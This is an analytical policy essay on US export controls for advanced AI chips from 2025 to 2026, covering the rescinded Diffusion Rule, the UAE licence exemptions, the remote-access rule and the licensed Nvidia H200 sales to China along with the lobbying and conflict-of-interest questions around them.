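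A national authorisation let a company bypass its country's quota and gave it access to more than six times the TPP available to the entire country, or roughly 300,000 H100s, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). The law firm warned clients that companies without an authorisation were now racing other local importers for the quota. A first-come quota gives importers a reason to order chips before they need them, much as Indian firms collected licences for factories they had no immediate plans to build.

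An exception for small orders let exporters ship more than 24 million TPP, or over 1,500 H100s, without a licence. The Diffusion Rule also required a licence to export the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. BIS removed that requirement in November 2026, five months after the government used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

The caps limited how much BIS could allow in total, but BIS still decided which applications to approve and which companies qualified for an authorisation. It described the rule as a three-year roadmap that would give industry predictability, though it declined to set allocations for later years.

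### The rescission

On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would replace it. The Commerce Department argued that the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. The administration also thought that blanket restrictions could push allies and emerging markets towards Chinese suppliers, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The caps never took effect, so these predictions remain untested.

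BIS repealed the rule amid protests from industry and US allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Gulf governments had been furious about being placed in the middle tier, and Nvidia welcomed the repeal. President Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE the same week and announced a series of large chip deals there. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* observes that many of the terms remained undisclosed. The administration's general objections to the rule did not depend on the tour, but the repeal removed a cap that those deals might have exceeded.

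BIS did not repeal the rule until November 2026. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials to ignore it until then. For eighteen months, exporters therefore had to read a worldwide licence requirement alongside announcements about which parts of it BIS would enforce. This gave officials more discretion than the quotas had, because they could enforce more or less of the rule without amending it.

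BIS warned exporters about rented chips on the day it dropped the quotas. It said they should treat it as a red flag if a data centre planned to use the chips to train AI models for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country, out of concern that such models could support work on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not create a general licence requirement for rentals, so an exporter who investigated and found no such use could go ahead.

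### Subsidising exports

The administration then moved to promote exports. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), an executive order of 23 July, required the Commerce Department to create an American AI Exports Program within 90 days. Groups of companies would propose "full-stack" packages, each combining chips and data-centre services, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for a field such as education or health care. The companies would name the target countries, explain who would own and operate the data centres, and list the federal support they wanted.

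The Secretary of Commerce selects the winning packages in consultation with three other departments and the White House science office. These packages get priority access to federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and paid feasibility studies. The Commerce Department launched the programme on 21 October 2025, according to the law firm Baker Botts. CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime* quotes the department's later plan to assemble a "menu of priority AI export packages".

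*Promoting the Stack*, by the think tank IAPS, describes the programme as in some ways an alternative to the Diffusion Rule. The paper explains that the programme uses bundling because a country that buys American chips as part of a package may commit to running American models on them instead of Chinese ones. But companies rarely build data centres for specific applications, and IAPS was unsure whether the subsidies would make up for the lost flexibility.

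Acceptance into the programme does not remove the need for an export licence. The order requires applicants to comply with export controls and gives them no faster route through licensing. Two parts of the Commerce Department therefore handle the same sale, with the International Trade Administration promoting the package and BIS deciding whether the chips can be exported. The two could conflict if the International Trade Administration arranged a loan for a data centre and BIS refused to license its chips.

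### Chip licences for the Gulf

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, as Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, relates. The Diffusion Rule's caps give a sense of the scale:

790,000,000 / 35,000 ≈ 22,600 TPP per chip

Under the old rule, an order of 35,000 chips would have exceeded a whole country's cap if each chip had more than about 1.4 times the TPP of an H100. The GB300, which is a generation newer, is well above that, so such an order would have required a company authorisation.

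The Wall Street Journal report *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, carried by Hindustan Times, describes a laborious licensing process that could take months and often ran late. The process also affected American companies, because Microsoft and OpenAI needed licences for the data centres they planned in the UAE.

In July 2026 the UAE escaped most of this process. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country into a more trusted group and listed the buyers there that no longer needed licences for AI chips:

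| Buyer in the UAE | Treatment from July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government agencies | No licence |
| G42 and Core42, one of its companies | No licence until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI | No licence |
| MGX, an investment company | Licence, which BIS intends to review "favorably" |
| Other companies | Licence, unless BIS adds them to the list |

G42 and Core42 can keep their status after April 2027 by becoming US companies or by applying again. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become mostly American-owned. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The deadline makes the process more predictable, but the criteria help much less with this because the Secretary assesses US national security and foreign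 policy interests case by case, including the applicant's record of compliance.

Listed companies gained an advantage over competitors that still had to apply for licences. Anthropic was not among the eight American companies listed, although it could rent capacity from some of them. BIS estimated that the change would save applicants about 50 licence applications and $950 in paperwork a year. The Journal reported that industry analysts thought the UAE's greater access to chips could be worth billions of dollars.

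Officials said they favoured the UAE because it had fought alongside the United States against Iran in 2026 and was the largest US trading partner in the Middle East. BIS also cited Emirati direct investment in the United States "valued at over $1 trillion". The Journal and Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* describe a sum of that size as a promise, which the Journal puts at $1.4 trillion. This matters in judging the bargain because the UAE has the chips whether or not all the money arrives.

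Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, controls G42 and led a long campaign for access to American chips. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale. MGX had also used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the new rule.

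The White House denied any conflict of interest. When Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked Kessler whether the arrangement was a pay-to-play scheme, he replied that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump's family or World Liberty's executives. He called the agreement one of the administration's most significant achievements.

These reports do not show that the US granted the exemption in return for the investment. The war is a plausible reason for the timing, since Emirati officials lobbied the White House after it began and got a warmer response than before. But the previous year, Commerce Department staff had advised against relaxing the controls, partly because G42 used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, according to Mail.ru's Russian summary of *Politico*'s reporting. Senior officials, including Kessler, reportedly disregarded the advice. Without published criteria,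 outsiders cannot tell whether these officials had better information about G42's security or gave more weight to the alliance, the investment or something else.

Saudi Arabia and Israel did not get the same treatment. In late 2026 the Saudi company Humain still needed licences to buy chips, while G42, in the United Arab Emirates, could buy them without licences for a few more months.

### Did Chinese subsidiaries still need licences?

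The decision to stop enforcing the Diffusion Rule also cast doubt on the November 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers abroad, which BIS may not have intended. That requirement originally had its own clause. The Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips into the new worldwide licence requirement, which BIS announced in May 2025 it would not enforce. An exporter could reasonably wonder whether a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia still needed a licence for those chips.

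The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said on 31 May 2026 that the licence requirement still applied. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had never covered it. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) said the guidance closed an ambiguity.

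Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) states that the Commerce Department "belatedly acknowledged" having let Chinese firms buy advanced chips without a licence for over a year. The guidance contains no such acknowledgement, and a bureau spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that it clarified requirements "in place since 2023". Some lawyers had read the law that way from the start. The Mondaq analysis of the May 2025 announcement listed licence requirements for Chinese-owned companies worldwide among the controls that BIS had left unchanged.

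The legal requirement therefore probably survived, but exporters may not have obeyed it. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the May 2025 announcement created a loophole and that nobody knew how many chips had been shipped through it. BIS also let "bona fide operators" of existing data centres keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. It didn't define the phrase (Holland & Knight, 2026), so operators could not be sure it covered them.

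Former officials have since alleged that enforcement was weak even where the law was clear. BIS added no companies to its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign buyers, for a year after 9 October 2025. Unnamed sources told CBS News (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*) that Lutnick and Kessler had held back dozens of investigations involving Nvidia chips after repeated meetings with the company's executives. A spokesman for Lutnick called the allegations that he interfered "completely false". If the sources are right, Nvidia gained more from officials' discretion over enforcement than it could have from a change to the written rules, and with less publicity.

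### The remote-access rule

BIS finally dealt with rented chips in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million TPP:

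12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

This is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders allowed.

| Limit | Million TPP | H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| National authorisation, 2025 | More than 4,740 | More than 299,000 |
| Country cap, 2025 | 790 | 49,900 |
| Small-order exception, 2025 | More than 24 | More than 1,500 |
| Remote-access threshold, 2026 | 12 | 758 |

The first three limits cover chips that a buyer imports, while the last covers computing power that restricted companies use. A data centre with 50,000 H100s can rent 700 of them to Chinese companies without triggering the new requirement.

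A cluster at the threshold is far too small to train a frontier model in a useful time. At 40 per cent of its rated speed, it would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations and just over a year to perform 10²⁵. The threshold may be this low because BIS also wants to limit the running of advanced models, which takes less computing power. The threshold applies to "linked data centers" that pool their resources, so operators cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's work over several connected sites.

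The licence requirement also applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre starts renting more than the threshold to restricted companies, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. Operators already doing this had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports. American operators get no general exception. But data centres may provide unlimited computing power for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online retailers, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

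Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The duty extends beyond direct customers, because a company in Singapore might rent the chips to train a model for a Chinese firm. In *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Holland & Knight expects a significant compliance burden for chip designers, exporters, cloud providers and data centres. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves restricted customers from the rest.

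A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of the customer. BIS chose these countries because it saw an unacceptable risk that buyers there would divert chips to China. The Secretary of Commerce can add others. Exports to about 40 countries already needed licences, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Recipients in the five countries with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. A Malaysian data-centre company must therefore wait for a licence to buy chips that Microsoft can import into Malaysia without one. This will probably help American cloud companies compete there.

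BIS will review applications under the remote-access control case by case, so officials keep wide discretion. They can also use an is-informed letter to notify a particular company that it needs a licence for a specified transaction.

It is unclear whether BIS has the legal power to impose all of the new rule. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over remote access, but Congress did not pass it. The new rule regulates chips based on how they are used, which is closer to export law than directly controlling rentals would be, but it departs from BIS's earlier advice on cloud services. BIS also said that its 2023 requirement had always covered chips in a data centre where a Chinese company was the main remote user, and advised companies that had violated it to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls these claims about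 past deployments significant but contestable.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also unusually attributes both the rule's text and the decision to issue it to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. BIS must nevertheless administer it, and in the same week a congressional committee released records of licences that the bureau had granted for sales of AI chips directly to Chinese companies. The rule and these licences conflict in purpose, unless the conditions on direct sales give the US government more control than it has over rented chips.

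### Compensating control or late correction

The control on rented chips compensates for a gap in the earlier limits on buying them, and BIS described it as "a logical extension of existing controls". The gap existed before the Diffusion Rule was rescinded, since ByteDance was already renting from American cloud companies in January 2025, when the rule had just appeared. The rule would have limited the number of chips in Malaysia, but its national caps were based on who imported chips and where, not on who rented them.

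The licence requirement for the five countries is better described as a late correction. All five were in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier, where most large shipments would have needed a licence. BIS abandoned that requirement in May 2025 and restored it for these countries eighteen months later, without the rule's caps. In 2025 it could instead have kept the requirement for high-risk destinations and dropped it for countries such as Switzerland.

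The rule appeared in November 2026, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. He had admitted an affair with a woman whom US intelligence agencies believed to be a Chinese spy, which China denied. She had run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought up to $13 billion worth of Nvidia servers. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Lawyers had already been expecting such a rule before then, so the scandal more likely hastened it than inspired it.

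### Fixed quotas and negotiated licences

A published quota should be easier to plan around than a negotiated licence, as long as the government keeps it in place. Under the Diffusion Rule, an Indian company could have calculated its country's cap in chips and looked up the security requirements for an authorisation. An Emirati company in 2025 had no comparable way to predict what the US government would want in return for a licence. But the rule lasted only four months, and companies that had spent money preparing for it got nothing for it.

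Quotas also attract lobbying. Governments can press for a higher tier, as the Gulf states did, and manufacturers can press for repeal, as Nvidia did. If they succeed, every importer in the country or every seller of chips benefits, so each has some reason to leave the expense to others. An exemption for a named company benefits mainly that company, so the company has more reason to lobby for it. The UAE list named ten companies and included a promise of favourable treatment for an eleventh.

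The main argument for negotiation is that Washington can get something in return. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that Gulf states have few other sources of advanced chips and would accept conditions to get them. G42's agreement to cut its Chinese ties in 2024 was one such concession, and its planned move to American ownership may be another. A uniform national cap cannot secure such concessions by itself, but the Diffusion Rule's company authorisations could have secured some through conditions that every applicant knew in advance.

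The United States collected part of the economic rent on scarce chips as investment pledges and military cooperation. An auction would have raised a sum that anyone could check. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what the United States had received for relaxing its controls on the UAE.

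## Nvidia H200 sales to China: an export licence and an import approval

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to "approved customers" in China if the US government received a 25 per cent cut. Until then, the best AI chip Nvidia could legally sell there was the H20, a weaker version of the same product. The H200 is almost six times as powerful, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025). Nvidia needed a licence from BIS for these sales, and its customers needed Beijing's permission to buy. By May 2026 BIS had approved almost 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its American rival AMD, but Chinese customers had received none of them.

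### The H20 licences

In April 2025 BIS had also stopped sales of the H20, using is-informed letters, according to HSF Kramer's *Chipmakers confirm new US export licensing approach consistent with US-China framework agreement*. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reports that the government told Nvidia the licence requirement would last "for the indefinite future". By July BIS appeared willing to grant licences again, and the administration then approved H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

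The Chinese government responded by telling companies to stop buying H20s, citing security concerns. Nvidia earned only about $60 million under the licences, according to International Business Times UK's *NVIDIA CEO Says White House Asked for $25M Ballroom Gift* (2026). At 15 per cent, the US government's share would have been $9 million.

Some analysts thought China was holding out for a better chip, according to *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia's H200 Chip to China*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that some White House officials saw the failure of the H20 as a win for Nvidia's Chinese competitors and looked for a chip that Beijing would accept. China's import restriction therefore helped to loosen US export controls.

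### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the president's announcement into a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously reviewed applications to send such chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning that applicants should expect a refusal. The rule replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800, the same as the older H100. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too fast. The chips must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so a new Nvidia chip designed to fit just under the limits would not qualify.

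The rule contains a quota. The total computing power of a given chip sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of what American customers have received for use in the United States, counting from the chip's first commercial shipment there to the date of the application. If American customers had received a million H200s, the limit for China would be

1,000,000 × 0.5 = 500,000 chips

Because the quota counts past sales, China can receive large numbers of a chip that American buyers have mostly stopped ordering, but very few of one that has only just gone on sale in the United States.

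The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. This is hard for BIS to check. In December 2025 Nvidia was making very few H200s because it was focusing on newer products, so a large Chinese order would have required new production. Whether that production would have displaced chips for American users depends on what the factory would have made instead, and Nvidia and its manufacturer know that much better than BIS does.

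The conditions require the exporter to confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, describe the security of the building that will house them, and explain how the buyer checks its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list the intended users from China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran. Those users need BIS's agreement to pass the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone BIS doesn't know about.

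Nvidia must therefore vouch for companies it does not control, in a country where American officials cannot inspect freely. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told members of Congress in December 2026 that he did not know of any checks Nvidia had made on the H200s after they reached China. That account comes from Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, in The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*.

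Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips to confirm that they are no more capable than the application states. The laboratory must also be headquartered there and have no financial stake in the sale. BIS can disqualify a laboratory "at any time and for any reason", which suspends the exporter's access to case-by-case review until the exporter finds another.

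An applicant who meets every condition still has no right to a licence. BIS will consider only qualifying applications on their merits, but it does not explain in the rule why officials would approve one and refuse another. BIS described the policy as "discretionary" and expected about 100 extra applications a year.

### How the government collects 25 per cent

The charge comes from a separate presidential proclamation, not the BIS rule. The proclamation imposes a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the United States on their way to customers elsewhere, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

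Case-by-case review covers only chips exported from the United States, where they must also be tested. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips sent to China from any other country. Because the H200 is made in Taiwan, Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States, pay the tariff, have the laboratory test them and then ship them to China.

The administration had a legal reason to prefer this detour. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its licensing powers, forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with a licence application. Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) reports that former officials raised this objection to the government's 15 per cent share of H20 revenue, and that a BIS official noted that the H20 licences did not mention the payment. The Constitution also prohibits taxes on exports.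 ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that the tariff may be a way to collect the money without breaking the ban on fees.

According to Meeks, Teter testified that Trump personally negotiated the government's cut with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Teter had warned the company that it had no legal or constitutional way to simply hand over its profits, and Meeks said the administration then "concocted a workaround". Meeks is a political opponent summarising closed testimony, but the rule's design is consistent with this account.

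The best legal defence of the charge is that a tariff is a tax on imports, and the chips do enter the country. But the tariff applies only to chips that will leave again, and they enter the United States only because the licensing rule requires it. A court that looked at the effect of the charge could treat it as a licence fee or an export tax. The question might never reach a court, because the companies with the clearest reason to sue are the ones that received the licences.

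The charge also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales. Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months that ended in October 2026. If the tariff applied to the full amount, it brought in

$2.4 billion × 0.25 = $600 million

None of this makes the chips safer to sell. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi objected to the H20 payment because he said it presented American security principles as "negotiable for the right fee". A charge can be defended as a way to capture some of Nvidia's rent, as a fee captured rent in the quota example from India, but only if the sale itself is acceptable.

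### China's control over purchases

Before December 2025, the Chinese government had barred state-funded data centres and technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips. ByteDance and Alibaba asked Nvidia about the H200 within days of Trump's announcement, but they could not order it without Beijing's approval. Regulators called in both companies and Tencent, another large technology firm, and asked how many H200s they would need. The companies expected to have to explain the purpose of each purchase.

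Over the following months regulators reportedly told companies to pause their orders, then allowed purchases in special cases. They also tied some H200 purchases to purchases of domestic chips, which the government was trying to promote. Scrutiny grew after the State Council, China's cabinet, issued two regulations on supply-chain security, according to TrendForce.

Each government was trying to get something out of the same sale, and their demands could add up to more than the sale was worth. Suppose a Chinese company would pay up to $45,000 for a chip that Nvidia can supply for $30,000, including ordinary profit. If Washington takes 25 per cent of the price, Nvidia keeps

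$45,000 × 0.75 = $33,750

and the sale goes ahead. Now suppose Beijing also requires the buyer to take domestic chips that are worth $6,000 less to it than they cost. The buyer will then pay at most $39,000 for the H200, which leaves Nvidia with

$39,000 × 0.75 = $29,250

Nvidia would not sell at that price, even though the chip is worth $15,000 more to the buyer than it costs to supply. This is Shleifer and Vishny's problem of several approvers, except that no authority above Washington and Beijing can lower the combined charge. Beijing may also have welcomed the loss of some of these sales, since each one took a customer from a Chinese chipmaker.

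China allowed its first H200 purchases between May and July 2026. In August it approved further imports but reportedly required most of the chips to stay outside the mainland. A buyer that met this condition would probably lose its chance of an American licence, because the US rule offers case-by-case review only when the user of the chips is in China or Macau. A Chinese company that installed its H200s in Malaysia, for example, would face a presumption of denial. Installing them in Hong Kong might satisfy both governments, because it is outside the mainland but US export rules treat it as part of China.

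### Approvals and deliveries

The public learned the size of the American approvals on 19 November 2026, when Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish BIS's licensing records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) calls the release the most detailed in the act's history. From December 2025 to 11 May 2026, companies applied to send 3,444,160 AI chips to China. BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, in 21 applications. The records mark every approved order as not shipped.

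Several of the approvals are for the same number of chips. The table shows the larger ones that Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* describes:

| Supplier | Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Nvidia | ByteDance | About 75,000 |
| AMD | Beijing Zitiao, owned by ByteDance | About 75,000 |
| Nvidia | Tencent | 75,000 |
| AMD | Orient Power, owned by Tencent | 75,000 |
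| AMD | DiDi, a ride-hailing company | 75,000 |
| Nvidia | DiDi | 24,780 |

The six approvals of about 75,000 make up just over half the total. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Alibaba had asked for about 950,000 chips, while Tencent, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD received everything they asked for. BIS seems to have capped each licence at 75,000 chips. If so, officials used their discretion consistently, but the January rule contains no such number and a new applicant could not have known about it. The cap also did not limit each customer's total, because Tencent and ByteDance could each get another 75,000 chips from AMD.

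These quantities are large by the standards of other US rules. One licence for 75,000 H200s is 50 per cent above the Diffusion Rule's cap for a whole country. Running together at 40 per cent of their rated speed, those chips would perform 10²⁶ operations, the usual American threshold, in about 39 days.

The official accounts of how many chips China received differ because they refer to different dates. A Commerce Department official told Congress on 24 February that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In mid-May, about ten Chinese companies had American approval, but none had received a delivery. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) attributes the delay to both Beijing's security concerns and the export rules. On 14 July, BIS's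 head, Jeffrey Kessler, testified that there had been "very few shipments" compared with the number of licences.

Nvidia's accounts support Kessler. H200 sales to China made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended on 26 July, and the company said Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling everything its licences covered. The $2.4 billion came in the next quarter, after Beijing's August approvals, and made up 2.2 per cent of data-centre revenue. At an assumed $25,000 to $35,000 per chip, that would be roughly 69,000 to 96,000 H200s, about a tenth of the number BIS had approved for both suppliers by May.

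Nvidia has since stopped all H200 shipments to China, including those with American approval. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told investors this on 17 November, two days before Mast published the records. The figure of 879,868 therefore measures what Washington was willing to allow. China received far fewer chips, largely because of its own government.

### Buyers on the Pentagon's list

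The committee's announcement highlighted approvals for companies that the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* names four, which were approved for 272,000 chips in total. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, Chris McGuire, a former US official, found it "astonishing" that more than 30 per cent of the chips went to such companies, and questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out a serious security review.

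Only one of the four was on the list when BIS approved the sales:

| Company | Chips approved | Listing |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | June 2026 |

On that basis, 17 per cent of the approved chips were for a company that the Pentagon had already listed. But the Pentagon added the other three, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, in February 2026 and then withdrew that version of the list, so BIS officials could have known of its suspicions while applications were still open.

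Being on the Defense Department's list does not by itself prohibit an export licence. BIS has its own definition of a military end user, and a company can meet one department's test without meeting the other's. But BIS says the Defense Department is one of four departments that approve the final conditions of these licences. The Defense Department therefore accepted sales to Tencent more than a year after listing the company, unless it objected and was overruled.

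### Nvidia's part in drafting the conditions

BIS issued the January rule without asking for public comments, as export law allows, but Nvidia and some of its Chinese customers saw BIS's proposed conditions for the sales. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, which draws on the committee's summary of Teter's testimony, Kessler gave them to Teter early in 2026. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu for their views, and the companies sent back edits. At Kessler's request, Teter then joined a call with several US agencies to explain the Chinese companies' position. It is unclear whether BIS accepted any of the edits.

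On one such call in January, Teter told more than a dozen officials that he was in a meeting with Trump and Huang, and said of the president, "He wants this to go fast." According to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which summarises reporting by Semafor, the draft would have made sellers identify their buyers' cloud customers before shipping, which Teter said would kill the deal. It would also have required sellers to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips, and Nvidia wanted to raise that threshold to the tens of thousands.

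The published rule still makes exporters list a buyer's intended cloud customers, so Nvidia did not entirely avoid that requirement. The conditions in the individual licences are not public and may be stricter or looser than the rule.

The call is the clearest evidence that anyone pressed officials to hurry. It shows a company using the president's name to influence its regulators, but not that they approved any application sooner as a result. Nvidia says the review and licensing took more than half a year, which could still have been fast for BIS at the time. In September 2025, The Wire China's *Walling Off China* reported that tens of thousands of applications were stuck and that the administration had removed many of the experts who used to shape export policy.

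BIS replied that agencies routinely work with individual companies on licence conditions and often change them in response to legitimate business concerns. This is reasonable, since a regulator that never consults exporters may write conditions nobody can follow. Consulting the intended buyers through the seller is harder to defend when the conditions are meant to restrict those buyers.

### What Nvidia spent and gained

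Nvidia's own spending on federal lobbying rose from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and the number of its lobbyists rose from 4 to 34, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Huang and President Trump discussed the H200 sales directly more than a dozen times, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Spoke To Trump*.

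In October 2025, two months before the H200 decision, Nvidia pledged $25 million towards a new White House ballroom. Huang testified that the administration had solicited the donation, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) reports that he said the donation had nothing to do with the chip sales. International Business Times UK notes that there is no public evidence that Nvidia made the pledge in exchange for the decision.

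Nvidia's 2025 lobbying spending and its ballroom pledge total about $30 million, a little over 1 per cent of its revenue from the H200 in China in a single quarter. The comparison is rough, because revenue is not the same as rent and Nvidia also lobbied on other matters. Still, the total is far below Krueger's extreme case, in which competition uses up the whole rent. Nvidia had no need to outspend rivals for the licences because there were so few. AMD was the only other important American seller of chips in this class, and Trump's announcement also covered AMD.

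Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials blocked Nvidia's earlier attempt to sell a reduced version of its Blackwell chip in China. BIS approved only a quarter of the chips that Nvidia and AMD applied to sell. Nvidia described its licences as "subject to strict conditions and limited volumes", and a spokesman defended Teter's dealings with officials as a "respectful back-and-forth" in Hindustan Times' *He Was Jensen Huang’s ‘Pit Bull’ in D.C. Now He’s Playing Defense*. The Commerce Department said the January rule had added significant national security requirements to the licensing process.

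These replies are consistent with the records, but they do not explain why Alibaba got 75,000 chips instead of none or 950,000. Nobody outside the government can judge how well BIS used its discretion without knowing the reasons it gave for approving each application.

### The dispute over selling the chips

Supporters of the sales think that export controls have mostly failed. Albergotti reports that White House officials who held this view pointed to the strong models DeepSeek and Alibaba had built despite the restrictions, and to Huawei's progress in making chips. Supporters argue that withholding American chips gives Huawei customers and the income to improve. Huang told Trump that Chinese developers who became used to domestic technology would build expertise that could eventually threaten American leadership.

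The H200 was a compromise that Lutnick and the White House AI adviser David Sacks both supported. It is good enough to compete with Huawei's products but well behind Nvidia's best. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026) reports a similar argument from some Republicans in Congress, who said China would come to rely on a second-rate chip that it could not make itself. Representative Bill Huizenga supported the rule but warned that regulations "are only as good as your willingness to enforce them".

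Opponents dispute the claim about Huawei. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, wrote to Lutnick that Huawei's apparent gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, he expected Huawei's next chip, made entirely in China, to be worse. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could grow to 17 times by 2027.

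If this is right, the H200 fills a need that Chinese manufacturers cannot. Chinese companies wanted it mainly for training models, where domestic chips could not match it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues that even limited sales help the Chinese military by closing that quality gap. Moolenaar adds that total computing power matters more than the efficiency of each chip, so many older chips would still benefit China strategically.

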